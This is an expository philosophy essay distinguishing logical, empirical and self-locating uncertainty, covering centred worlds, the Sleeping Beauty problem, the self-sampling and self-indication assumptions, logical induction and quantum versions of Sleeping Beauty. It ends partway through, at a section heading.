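# Logical and indexical uncertainty in anthropic problems, and what goes wrong when they are confused

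## What is the difference between not knowing a fact and not knowing where you are?

Anthropic reasoning is the study of what people may infer from the fact that they exist, and that they exist at a particular place and time. In its standard problems, someone does not know her own position, such as which of two identical rooms she is in, what day it is, or whether she is an original person or a duplicate. Usually she also does not know something about the world, such as how a coin landed. Philosophers describe both sorts of ignorance with credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. A credence alone does not show which sort of ignorance it describes, and some writers trace puzzles in the field to confusing the two.

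Two examples in which a physicist has a credence of 1/2 show the difference. In the first, she fires a photon, a single particle of light, at a half-silvered mirror, which gives the photon an even chance of bouncing off or passing through. Until she checks her detectors, her credence that it passed through is 1/2. In the second, she wonders whether a particular far-off decimal digit of pi is even. She has not computed it and has no reason to favour either answer, so her credence is again 1/2. Only one answer about pi could ever have been right, and a long enough calculation would have given it to her. But on one interpretation of quantum mechanics, both answers about the photon are right, because it bounces off in one part of reality and passes through in another, and there is a physicist in each.

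### Logical, empirical and indexical uncertainty

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a logical or mathematical fact, or about the output of a known computation, that could be resolved by enough thinking. The Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture tied to the distribution of the prime numbers, was long the obvious example, until Levent Alpöge released a proof on November 20, 2026. The proof was written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof were correct. A mathematician who gave the hypothesis a credence of 0.9 earlier that autumn was right to be unsure, even though it could not have been false.

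A digit of pi also becomes a less useful example once someone has computed it. Writers on this subject often use the trillionth digit, which the Japanese computer scientist Yasumasa Kanada had already passed in 2002; Science News reported that the 1,241,100,000,000th decimal digit is 5. The record is now 314 trillion digits, according to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026). Someone who has never looked up the trillionth digit is still logically uncertain about it, but she could end her uncertainty with a search, and anyone who offers her a bet on it may have searched already. The digit in position 10<sup>100</sup> avoids this problem because nobody has computed it. A logical coin is a two-way choice that depends on such a digit, such as heads if it is even and tails if it is odd.

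Ordinary empirical uncertainty is uncertainty about which of several logically possible worlds is the actual one. For example, someone might not know whether it is raining in Lima, or whether the coin under a cup landed heads. Answering either question requires observation, because both possible answers are consistent with logic and mathematics, and thinking harder will not help.

Indexical uncertainty, which many authors call self-locating uncertainty, is uncertainty about one's own place in the world, including who one is, what time it is, and which copy or part of reality one occupies. Oddly, a person could know every mathematical truth and have a complete description of the world and still be uncertain in this way.

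### Worlds with a marked person

The modern discussion of that oddity goes back largely to the philosophers John Perry and David Lewis, who both published on it in 1979. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry recalls following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap, and eventually Perry realised that he was the shopper. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but only his new belief, "I am making a mess", explains why he stopped and rearranged his cart. Replacing "I" with a name or description leaves his behaviour unexplained, unless we add that Perry believed "I am that person", which uses "I" again. He also imagines two lost campers who trust the same guidebook and might agree on the truth of every sentence in it,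 yet still disagree about where they are.

In Lewis's purer example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) recounts it, two gods live in the same world and know everything that is true of it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna; the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Each still has something to learn even though he knows every fact about the world, just as someone with a perfect map may not know where he is on it.

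Perry concluded that what a person believes is distinct from the state of mind in which she believes it, whereas Lewis revised the account of what beliefs are about. Most work on anthropic problems follows Lewis, because his account provides objects to which probabilities can be assigned. A possible world is a complete way the universe might be, and a centred world is a possible world together with a marked person and time. Ninan (2013), in *Self-Location and Other-Location*, describes centred worlds as ways an individual might be.

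A centred world is a pair (*w*, *c*), where *w* is a possible world and *c*, the centre, is a person's place in it. Someone with purely empirical uncertainty divides her credence between (*w*₁, *c*) and (*w*₂, *c*). Someone with purely indexical uncertainty divides it between (*w*, *c*₁) and (*w*, *c*₂). Logical uncertainty does not fit this scheme. If the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi is even, it is even in every possible world, so there is no *w* to which a person could assign her credence that it is odd. Any probability distribution over possible worlds must give "even" either 1 or 0, so a credence of 1/2 in a mathematical claim needs a separate theory.

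### A test, and what it does with the photon

We can classify a person's uncertainty by looking at an answer that is wrong for them and asking how it is wrong. It may be true for another person or at another time in the same world. It may be true nowhere in that world, although the world could have been that way. Or it may be impossible.

| Case | The answer that is wrong for this person | Kind of uncertainty |
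|---|---|---|
| A coin already tossed but still under a cup | Possible but untrue | Ordinary empirical |
| The photon, if both outcomes occur | True somewhere else | Indexical |
| The photon, if only one outcome occurs | Possible but untrue | Ordinary empirical |
| The 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi | Impossible | Logical |
| Two identical rooms with a person in each | True somewhere else | Indexical |

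The result of a past coin toss differs from a digit of pi, even though neither can change. The coin could have landed the other way, and the person cannot calculate how it landed from what they know.

The photon takes up two rows because its classification depends on physics. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, both outcomes of the measurement occur, and the world divides into branches, each with its own history. If this is true, the physicist may know everything about what will happen before the photon reaches the mirror. She becomes indexically uncertain after the division, when there is a physicist in each branch and neither has yet looked at the detectors. If a measurement instead has a single outcome, there is one physicist and one result, and she is in the same position as someone looking at the cup. A quantum coin (a two-way choice that a quantum measurement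 settles) is therefore a source of indexical uncertainty only if many-worlds holds.

Physicists disagree about whether many-worlds is true, so a careful person will have a mixture of both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose she gives many-worlds a credence of 0.4 and splits her credence evenly between the two outcomes in each case. She then has a credence of 0.2 in being in the branch where the photon passed through and 0.2 in being in the one where it bounced off. She also has a credence of 0.3 in each of the two possible single-outcome worlds. Her total credence that the photon passed through is still 1/2, but only two-fifths of that is indexical.

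*Against Self-Location* (Adlam, 2024) counts an entire multiverse as one possible world. On this convention, the branches of "many-worlds" are places within a possible world, not possible worlds in the philosopher's sense. The same reasoning can apply to the ordinary coin. If the universe is so large that somewhere an exact duplicate of the person sits before an exact duplicate of the cup, with the coin the other way up, then her uncertainty about the coin is at least partly indexical too. Her uncertainty about a digit of pi cannot become indexical in this way, because the digit is the same everywhere, however large the universe is.

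Adlam also distinguishes pure self-locating uncertainty from a superficial kind. The uncertainty is pure only when the alternatives belong to the same possible world and the people in those positions have the same experiences. A person who wakes without an alarm and does not know the time is, in a sense, unsure where she is in time, but her uncertainty is only superficially self-locating. She woke only once that morning, so if she woke at seven, "I woke at nine" is true of nobody in her position and describes a different possible world, in which she slept longer. The standard example of pure uncertainty is Dr Evil, who receives a credible message that somebody has made a perfect duplicate of him and must now wonder whether he is the duplicate. By this standard, Perry's lost campers are only superficially uncertain, since there is no second pair of campers beside the other lake. From here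 on, "indexical" means the pure kind.

Rewording a question can change whether it expresses self-locating uncertainty. In another of Adlam's cases, an experimenter makes two copies of a woman, destroys the original, and dyes one copy's hair blue and the other's green. Before finding a mirror, each copy can ask "Is my hair blue?" This is pure self-locating uncertainty, because one copy has blue hair and the other does not. "Does the copy on the far left have blue hair?" is an ordinary empirical question with the same answer for both copies, so the test works only if the question stays in the first person.

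The distinction affects where credences come from. Biology determines when a sleeper wakes, so her credences about the time can follow the statistics of sleep. Dr Evil and his duplicate both exist, and no physical process makes a person one rather than the other, so Dr Evil has no comparable statistics to follow. Adlam concludes that no assignment of pure self-locating credences is rationally compelling. Many philosophers disagree and think that Dr Evil ought to divide his credence equally, since nothing in his experience favours either answer. If Adlam is right, the 1/2 for the identical rooms is much less secure than the 1/2 for the coin.

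### Facts that are the same everywhere

The digit of pi could not have had a different value, and its value is the same for everyone. These two features are easy to confuse, but many ordinary facts have only the second. Suppose the two identical rooms are in one building, and neither occupant knows whether the building is in Oslo or Lima. It could have been in either city, so this is ordinary empirical uncertainty. But the answer is the same for both occupants, and walking from one room to the other will not change it.

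A shared fact is a mathematical or empirical fact that has the same value at every location under comparison. In terms of centred worlds, it does not vary with *c* when *w* is fixed. A logical fact does not vary with *w* either, so every logical fact is a shared fact. The location of the building is a shared fact but not a logical one, because it can vary with *w*.

Whether a fact is shared depends on which locations you compare. If many-worlds is true, the photon's path differs between branches, but within one branch it is the same for everyone in the laboratory. The laws of physics are the same in all branches.

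Many disputed cases in anthropic reasoning depend on empirical facts that are the same for everyone, such as how many people will ever live or how often large asteroids strike the Earth. Writers sometimes use a digit of pi in such a case to emphasize that moving about cannot change the answer, but any fact that is the same for everyone would show this. An argument about pi also applies to asteroids if it relies only on the answer being the same for everyone, but not if it relies on the wrong answer being impossible.

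### Sleeping Beauty

The best-known problem in the field combines a shared fact with an uncertain location. Elga (2000) describes it in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Researchers put a woman, Beauty, to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. All wakings feel the same, and she knows the plan in advance. The problem is to determine what her credence in heads should be when she wakes.

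Halfers answer 1/2 because the coin is fair and, they argue, waking tells Beauty nothing new about it, since she already knew she would wake at least once. Thirders answer 1/3. They imagine repeating the experiment 1,000 times. About 500 tosses land heads and produce about 500 wakings, while the other 500 or so land tails and produce about 1,000. Only about a third of the wakings therefore follow heads, and thirders take Beauty's question to be about the waking she is in now.

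Elga's argument for the thirder answer does not rely on repeating the experiment. When Beauty wakes, she is in one of three situations: heads and Monday (H1), tails and Monday (T1), or tails and Tuesday (T2). If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, so T1 and T2 deserve equal credence. If she learned instead that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the researchers wake her on Monday whatever happens and so could wait to toss the fair coin until afterwards. H1 and T1 therefore deserve equal credence too, which gives each of the three situations a credence of 1/3.

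Both answers face an objection. A halfer who accepts that T1 and T2 are equally likely must give H1 a credence of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, the usual rule for updating on evidence raises her credence in heads to (1/2) ÷ (3/4), or 2/3, even though the coin is fair and may not have been tossed yet. Thirders have to explain why her credence in heads should fall from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on waking, when she has learned nothing new about the world and could have predicted the change. Elga argues that her position in time has become relevant to how the coin lands. On waking, she has a credence of 2/3 that it is Monday, in which case heads has a probability of 1/2, and a credence of 1/3 that it is Tuesday, in which case heads is ruled out. Her credence in heads is the weighted average of these probabilities, which is 1/3.

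Whether the coin landed heads or tails is an empirical question, but if it landed tails, whether today is Monday or Tuesday is an indexical one. The coin's result is the same on both days, but if Elga is right, learning which day it is can still give Beauty evidence about that result. People separately dispute whether it would matter if the researchers used a quantum coin or a logical one.

### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

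The two answers rest on two general rules. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), one reasons as if one were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in a chosen class, called the reference class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one reasons as if one were drawn at random from all possible observers, which favours hypotheses with more observers in one's situation.

In *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives this example. A machine in an otherwise empty world tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates two people in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. On tails it creates only the black-bearded person. Heads therefore means more observers, the reverse of Beauty's case. Everyone spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on, when each can see his own beard.

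Under SSA, a person in the dark gives heads a probability of 1/2, because he would find himself in the dark whichever way the coin fell. Then the lights come on and he sees that he has a black beard. He was certain to have one if the coin fell tails but had only one chance in two if it fell heads, so his credence in heads falls to (1/2 × 1/2) ÷ (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3. Under SIA, he gives heads 2/3 in the dark, because there are two possible observers on heads and one on tails. Seeing the black beard then lowers his credence to 1/2.

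| Rule | Credence in heads, in the dark | Credence in heads, after seeing a black beard |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, everyone in one reference class | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| SIA | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Bostrom's version of SSA, with separate reference classes | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last row is Bostrom's own proposal. He rejects SIA, but he also dislikes the fall to 1/3, since the same reasoning applied to the human race would favour hypotheses on which few people come after us. He instead applies SSA to observer-moments, which are brief stretches of an observer's life, and lets the reference class change with what the observer knows. A man who has seen his black beard then compares himself only with others who have seen theirs, so seeing it favours neither result. But his credences before and after seeing it are then not related by the usual rule for updating, which would take him from 1/2 to 1/3.

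SIA and SSA give different answers here because the coin decides how many people there are. When that number is fixed, they agree. Bostrom describes two people in dark rooms, neither of whom remembers how long they have been there. One spends two hours in Room 1, and the other spends one hour in Room 2. Two-thirds of the observer-moments are in Room 1, so at any moment each person should have a credence of 2/3 in being there. SIA doesn't change this, because no rival hypothesis has more observers. Beauty's case is different because the coin decides how many times she wakes. Applied to wakings instead of people, SIA gives the thirder's 1/3. SSA gives the halfer's 1/2, provided that the reference class contains only Beauty's own wakings in the experiment.

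## Can a mathematical fact have a probability?

A credence of 1/2 that a given digit of pi is even cannot be part of a probability distribution over possible worlds. The ordinary rules of probability also exclude it, even when they are stated without reference to worlds.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a short proof that a person who obeys the rules of probability cannot be unsure about a digit of pi. Let *A* be "1 + 1 = 2" and let *B* be "the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is a 7". If *A* implies *B*, then *B* must be at least as probable as *A*. If *B* is true, it follows from arithmetic, so *A* implies it, and the person must be as sure of *B* as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If *B* is false, she must be equally sure of its negation. Certainty about everything that logic and mathematics can prove is called logical omniscience.

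The usual defence of the rules is an argument about bets. It treats a person's credence in a claim as the price at which she would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that if her prices break the rules of probability, an opponent can choose a set of trades at those prices on which she loses money in every possible state of the world. Suppose she knows that pi begins 3.14159 and gives each candidate for the next digit a credence of 1/10. The next digit is 2 in every possible state, so an opponent who buys a ticket on 2 from her for 10 cents will always collect $1. By de Finetti's standard, her credences are irrational in the same way as pricing heads and tails at 80 cents each.

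Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory, complained in 1967 that a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi could comply with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that any attempt would lead to paradox, but could not prove it. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) quotes the passage at length.

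### Weakening the rules

One way to repair the theory is to apply its rules only to reasoning that the person has done. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that what counts as possible should depend on what she has worked out. She need not treat *B* as at least as probable as *A* until she has found that *A* implies *B*. Before computing a digit, she may divide her credence among ten answers.

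Under the standard rules of probability theory, two provably equivalent statements must have the same probability, however long the proof. In 2004, Haim Gaifman restricted the rules of inference that the theory takes for granted, so that logical equivalence no longer guarantees equal probability.

Hacking's proposal permits a credence of 1/2 that an uncomputed digit is even, but it also permits 0.99. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, it leaves open what the probabilities should be before there is a proof. Seidenfeld and colleagues add that if each person decides what is possible for her, there may be little difference left between coherent and incoherent credences. They object to Gaifman's approach because a real person's lapses need not fit any tidy restriction on inference, since she may follow a difficult proof and overlook an easy one. Neither proposal includes a theory of decision,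 so Savage's bettor still cannot tell whether the digit is worth computing.

### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction constrains credences in mathematical statements before a proof is found. It keeps the idea that someone who bets according to good credences should not lose money to a clever opponent. De Finetti's opponent may know every digit of pi, but the opponents in logical induction must do their own computing in limited time.

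Suppose that each day a reasoner publishes a price for every mathematical statement. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents represents a credence of 1/2. Meanwhile, a slow but reliable process proves theorems and adds them to a list. For example, the list on day *n* might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters.

The opponents are traders, which are programs that take the day's number and the history of prices and issue orders to buy and sell shares. Each trader must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Without that condition, a trader could profit at any price from a statement such as "this statement's price today is below 50 cents". At 49 cents the statement would be true, so a trader could profit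 by buying it, and at 50 cents it would be false, so a trader could profit by selling it. If orders change continuously, a trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 50 must do neither at some price in between.

We also need a way to value a trader's shares before anyone knows which statements are true. Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling statements true or false that is consistent, by simple propositional logic, with the theorems on the list so far. They call each labelling a "world", although many are impossible. For example, a digit of pi has the wrong value in some worlds until the list settles it. A trader's cash and shares have a definite value in each world.

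A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over every day and every world still open on that day, have a lower limit but no upper limit, so that the trader risks a limited loss for an unlimited gain. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a reasoner whose prices satisfy it is a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem joins the list on day 20, the trader has never risked more than $10, and its profit then grows by 50 cents a day without limit. Traders can also profit without knowing which statements are true. If the list says that at least one of two statements holds, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, then ten shares of each cost $5 together and are worth at least $10 in every open world.

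Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can produce prices that meet the criterion. Their program combines the traders into one and each day looks for prices at which this combined trader would make no trades.

Suppose that the reasoner keeps pricing statements of the form "this digit of pi is a 7" at 15 cents, for a sequence of positions that grows too quickly for any trader to compute the digits in time. A trader can sell one share, wait for the list to settle that digit, and then sell another. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, the trader keeps 15 cents on nine sales out of ten and loses 85 cents on the other, for an average profit of 5 cents a sale. Because it never has more than one unsettled bet and its winnings eventually exceed the losses from any bad streak, its losses are limited and its profits are not. Prices that stayed at 15 cents would therefore violate the criterion.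 A trader could similarly exploit prices that stayed below 10 cents by buying shares. The prices must therefore approach 10 cents, and by the same argument the prices of "this digit is even" must approach 50 cents. Once the list settles a particular digit, the price of the statement about it moves to 0 or $1.

The result assumes that no efficient method can pick out positions in pi where a 7 is more likely than usual. When Yuan (2016) explained the theory to mathematicians in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, whether pi is normal in base 10 was still an open problem. Normality requires, among other things, that each digit appear a tenth of the time in the long run.

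More seriously, the criterion constrains only the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one could set every price to zero on day 23 and still have a logical inductor, provided that the other days' prices were good. Likewise, a reasoner could satisfy the criterion while giving a credence of 0.99 to the claim that the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit is even, if it were sensible about all the others. Logical induction therefore supports 1/2 as a policy for a long series of similar questions, but does not show that 1/2 is the only reasonable credence for one digit. It also doesn't help Savage's bettor, since the algorithm cannot decide which questions deserve more thought, and its inventors call it "ultimately impractical".

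### If the digit were odd

A person needs only a credence that the digit is odd to make a single bet on it, but other reasoning requires her to say what else would probably be true if it were odd. With a coin, she can consider the possible worlds in which it fell tails and ask how often another claim holds among them. If the digit is even, there are no possible worlds in which it is odd. Classical logic also allows anything to be proved from a contradiction (the principle of explosion), so she could use "the digit is odd" and ordinary arithmetic to prove that 1 = 2, or that she will win the lottery.

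In *Logical Uncertainty*, Bloom and Demski turn this into an absurd bet. Someone gives each parity of the googolth digit (position 10<sup>100</sup>) a credence of 1/2. Let *Q* be whichever of the two claims, "the digit is even" or "the digit is odd", is false. A false mathematical claim implies anything, including that she will win a bet that pays $1 billion. She gives *Q* a credence of 1/2, so she should apparently value the bet at $500 million or more. The argument does not work as stated, because she does not know which claim *Q* is and so cannot carry out the deduction. But it reflects a real difficulty, because if she assumed the wrong parity and reasoned for long enough, she could prove both that she would win the bet and that she would lose it.

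We have a fairly clear way to describe a world in which the coin fell tails, which is to change the flick of the thumb slightly and let the laws of physics determine the rest. We have no similar method for the digit. It follows from the definition of pi, so to change it we would have to change either the definition, which would give us a different number, or arithmetic, which would leave it unclear what else stayed the same. We could refuse to draw the consequences beyond some point, but we would have to choose the point ourselves. A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives the example of a decision problem in which a person's reward depends on what she would have done "had the digit been even and you verified this". Unlike "had the coin landed tails and you looked", that description makes no sense if the digit is odd, because verifying it properly would have revealed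 that it was odd.

Mathematicians can answer questions of this sort. In 1993, they would have said that if Fermat's last theorem were false, some elliptic curves, a kind of cubic equation, must lack a property called modularity. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, the strictly correct answer has been that everything would follow, including 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues find the first answer more reasonable, but cannot guarantee that a logical inductor would give it. They define the probability of one statement given another in the usual way, as the price of both together divided by the price of the second. While the reasoner is still learning how the two statements are related, the pair can be priced higher than the second statement alone. If the pair costs 12 cents and the second statement costs 1 cent, the result is 1,200 per cent, so they cap the probability at 1. They also prove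 that the prices conditional on a statement form a logical inductor for the original theory with that statement added. But if the statement is false, the enlarged theory is inconsistent, and the result does not ensure that the conditional prices are sensible.

Some philosophers add impossible worlds to the possible ones, so that a person can give credence to a world in which the digit is odd. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, doubts that this explains anything. Suppose a weak chess player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. On the impossible-worlds account, he may have given credence to an impossible situation in which the move was safe, but it is unclear what that situation would be like. He did not think that his opponent's bishop couldn't move, or that he could ignore the threat after it moved. Schwarz concludes that the player had all the information he needed but failed to put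 it together. On a related model, which goes back to David Lewis, people store information in separate fragments. Schwarz finds this more promising but still too crude, since a person can often combine two or three facts but not seven or eight.

Schwarz's objection is persuasive if impossible worlds are meant to describe what goes on in people's minds. It matters less if they are only a way of recording credences. A bettor can assign half her credence to the label "odd" without saying what such a world would be like, and the worlds in logical induction are labels of this kind.

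### Is an unseen coin any different?

The blogger Ape in the coat argues in *What's the Deal with Logical Uncertainty* (2024) that uncertainty about a digit of pi needs no special theory. Suppose someone tosses a coin into an opaque box. The coin has already landed, so a person who gives each answer 1/2 is giving credence to a false statement, just as she does with the digit. Unlimited computing power would reveal only the digit, and a device that could see through the box would reveal only the coin. But in both cases, her credence describes what she knows without the means of finding out.

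Ape in the coat also rejects the demand for a consistent world in which pi is different, calling it an "isolated demand for rigor". Nobody can fully describe a world that matches all of a person's observations but in which the coin landed the other way, yet people assign probabilities to coins without complaint. This objection has some force, because an opponent who had peeked into the box could take the bettor's money as reliably as one who knew the digit. Only her credences about the digit fail de Finetti's test, because the test includes states in which the coin fell the other way but none in which pi is different.

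Still, the two cases differ slightly. As one commenter replied, a person who assumes tails reaches a contradiction only if she also has the premise that the coin landed heads, which she can't learn by reasoning alone. A person who assumes the wrong parity can derive a contradiction using only arithmetic.

Another commenter objected that a digit has the same value no matter how often anyone computes it, whereas a coin can land differently on different tosses. Ape in the coat replied that one particular toss cannot come out both ways either. We get 1/2 for a coin by thinking about tosses in general, and we can do the same with pi by treating the index of the digit as random. We then ask about an arbitrary digit we know nothing about, rather than the 10<sup>100</sup>th in particular. About half of such digits are even, so the probability that it is even is 1/2.

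The device gives the right number, and logical induction reaches the same number in a similar way, using the frequency among comparable digits. This approach works less well when it is unclear which questions are comparable. Yuan notes that before anyone tests a large number *N* for divisors, it has a chance of about 1 in ln *N* of being prime, or about 1 in 230 for a number near 10<sup>100</sup>. If we notice that its last digit is 5, we must compare it with other numbers ending in 5, and the chance falls to zero. For a conjecture such as Goldbach's, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, there is no obvious set of similar conjectures to count.

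Treating an index as random also differs from drawing one at random. If a machine randomly draws a position in pi without revealing it, "the chosen digit is odd" is an ordinary empirical claim, because the machine could have drawn another position. Even a logically omniscient person would give the claim a credence of about 1/2. Once the machine reveals the position, she knows the digit, while the rest of us still do not. Treating the index as random also doesn't turn logical uncertainty into uncertainty about location, because anyone who computed the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit would get the same result, whatever digits appear elsewhere in pi.

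Other replies to the post were about learning. One asked how to define the probability that P = NP, the conjecture that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, given that the trillionth digit of pi is odd. Ape in the coat called this a different and more complex problem than estimating a digit. That is fair, but it means the analogy between coins and digits does not cover everything we do with probabilities. Another commenter pointed out that a person can think about a coin for as long as she likes before choosing to look at it. In mathematics, thinking itself brings new information, often about claims she never meant to investigate, so it is hard to separate receiving evidence from working out what it means.

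Another suggestion was to rewrite the axioms so that they assign certainty only to the truths a person actually knows without observation, not to all those she could in principle deduce. Ape in the coat agreed and wondered why this was not already standard. But the suggestion is close to Hacking's proposal and has the same weakness, because it allows a probability of 1/2 without giving a reason to prefer it to 0.99.

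Someone making a single bet can therefore treat the coin and the digit alike. The difference appears when someone has to suppose that the digit has a particular value and reason from there.

### Evidence about a mathematical claim

Bayes' rule requires a supposition of this kind. To update on evidence, a person compares how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. When the claim is mathematical, one of those cases is impossible.

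People make such comparisons anyway, and often successfully. In a discussion of Yuan's article, the philosopher David Corfield imagined someone who is 50 per cent sure of a formula she has derived for the curved surface area of a cone with its top cut off. A friend points out that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. A correct formula was certain to pass this check. If her credence that the formula was wrong and would still pass was 0.1, her new credence in the formula is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 per cent.

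Chance events can be evidence about mathematics too. One reply to Ape in the coat described a test for prime numbers that uses randomly chosen smaller numbers. A prime passes every time, while a composite number fails for at least three-quarters of the choices. Each pass is therefore at least four times as likely if the number is prime. For a number near 10<sup>100</sup>, ten passes raise the probability that it is prime from about 1 in 230 to more than 99.9 per cent. The three-quarters figure comes from a theorem about composite numbers in general, so nobody has to imagine a world in which this particular prime is composite.

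Seidenfeld and colleagues show how one could learn a digit of pi by a similar method, picking points at random inside a circle and counting how many fall inside the largest square that fits in it. The expected share is 2/π, or about 0.6366. In their illustration, 10<sup>16</sup> points make it more than 99.9 per cent probable that the sixth decimal digit of pi is 2. Under the standard theory, a statistician can reason this way only if an assistant hides from her that the share she is estimating is 2/π, since otherwise she should already be certain of the digit. They suggest measuring how incoherent a person's credences are instead of only condemning them. They prove that someone with incoherent credences can bet according to Bayes' rule without becoming more incoherent, and that under suitable conditions her incoherence shrinks towards zero as the data accumulate. A person therefore need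 not be logically omniscient to learn by Bayes' rule.

In many anthropic puzzles, an experimenter consults a digit of pi and then follows a stated rule. Suppose the experimenter lights a green lamp with probability 90 per cent if the digit is even and 10 per cent if it is odd. Someone who sees a green lamp should raise her credence in "even" from 1/2 to 0.9, just as she would if the experimenter had used a coin. The experimenter's rule provides both of the probabilities she needs, so she doesn't have to describe the rest of an impossible world in which the digit has the other parity. The right update is less clear when the evidence is about her own location, such as "I am in the first room" or "today is Monday". The experimenter's rule determines who will be in which room, or awake on which day, for each parity. To apply Bayes' rule, she also needs the probability that she would be the person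 in that room or at that waking. SSA and SIA can disagree about that probability, whether the experimenter used a digit or a coin.

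## Does Sleeping Beauty's answer depend on the kind of coin?

Halfers and thirders usually assume that Beauty's answer should be the same for any fair coin. A more conciliatory view is that each side is right about a different kind of coin. Suppose the researchers use a quantum coin and many-worlds is true. Then there is a heads branch, in which Beauty wakes once, and a tails branch, in which she wakes twice. All three wakings exist and only one follows heads, so her credence in heads should be 1/3. Now suppose they use a logical coin, and wake her once if the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi is even (heads) and twice if it is odd (tails). Only one of these outcomes is possible, so there are never three wakings to count. Waking up cannot change the digit, and she was going to wake whatever it was, so her credence should stay at 1/2.

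This view's answer of 1/3 for a quantum coin follows from SSA as well as SIA, because all three wakings actually exist if many-worlds is true. Its answer for a logical coin requires rejecting SIA, which also counts merely possible wakings and so gives 1/3 whether a coin or a digit decides.

The argument about the digit also applies to an ordinary coin. If the coin has only one result, the wakings that would have followed the other result do not exist, so there are never three wakings to count. Anyone who accepts the argument for the digit should therefore also answer 1/2 for an ordinary coin in a single world. On this view, the answer depends on whether both of the coin's outcomes actually occur or only one does.

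### Two days or two branches

The philosopher Peter Lewis (not David Lewis) drew the opposite conclusion about many-worlds in *Quantum Sleeping Beauty* (2006). He argued that if both outcomes of a quantum measurement occur, consistency requires Beauty to answer 1/2.

Lewis begins with a simpler experiment without a coin. The researchers tell Beauty on Sunday that they will wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and will erase her memory in between. Lewis compares her to a blindfolded physicist who measures a particle that is equally likely to give the result "up" or "down". According to the many-worlds interpretation, the physicist divides into two successors, one for each result. In both cases, two later people (or stages of a person) remember the earlier one but not each other, and neither knows which of the two she is. Each should assign probability 1/2 to each possibility.

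The cases seem to differ beforehand. Supporters of many-worlds say that before the measurement, the physicist should have a credence of 1/2 that she will see "up", although she knows that one successor will see "up" and the other "down". They can hardly say anything else, because quantum mechanics predicts probabilities for results that have not happened yet. But Beauty is certain on Sunday that she will wake on Monday, so nobody thinks her credence in that should be 1/2.

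Lewis finds no good reason for this difference. If we treat the physicist like Beauty, many-worlds loses the probabilities that it needs. If we treat Beauty like the physicist, she must regard her two wakings after tails as though a second fair coin would select one of them. The full experiment then has three branches:

- The first coin lands heads, and she wakes on Monday (probability 1/2).
- The first coin lands tails and the second heads, and she wakes on Monday (1/4).
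- Both coins land tails, and she wakes on Tuesday (1/4).

Beauty wakes exactly once in each branch, so waking is no evidence about the first coin, and her credence in heads should be 1/2. Lewis concludes that a supporter of many-worlds must be a halfer. He adds that his argument holds whether the original coin is quantum or classical.

Papineau and Durà-Vilà, in *A thirder and an Everettian* (2008), agree that 1/2 is correct for the experiment with two coins, but deny that Beauty is in that experiment. After tails there is a single branch, which contains both of her wakings. Supporters of many-worlds give a credence below 1 only to futures that lie on separate branches, so they have no reason to replace "Beauty will wake on Monday and Tuesday" with "Beauty will wake on Monday or Tuesday". Papineau and Durà-Vilà concede that Lev Vaidman's account of probability in many-worlds might help Lewis.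 It bases a physicist's credence before a measurement on her successors' ignorance after it, and Beauty's later selves are ignorant in much the same way. But they would give up Vaidman's account if it implies that Beauty should doubt on Sunday that she will wake on Monday.

Lewis replied that the two situations are alike from the inside, whatever their physical differences. Papineau and Durà-Vilà answered in *Reply to Lewis* that people should match their credences to objective probabilities, which depend on physical structure. Each result of the measurement has an objective probability of 1/2 because it has its own branch, while waking on Monday and waking on Tuesday each have an objective probability of 1.

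Wilson (2014), in *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty*, objects that this answer confuses whether someone wakes on Monday with whether it is Monday now. By the first standard, both results of the measurement would also have a probability of 1, since someone is certain to see each. The objection is fair, but it does not save Lewis's argument, because a resemblance between days and branches does not show that two wakings in one branch should divide that branch's probability between them. To settle that, we need a rule for how much each waking counts.

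### The weight of a waking

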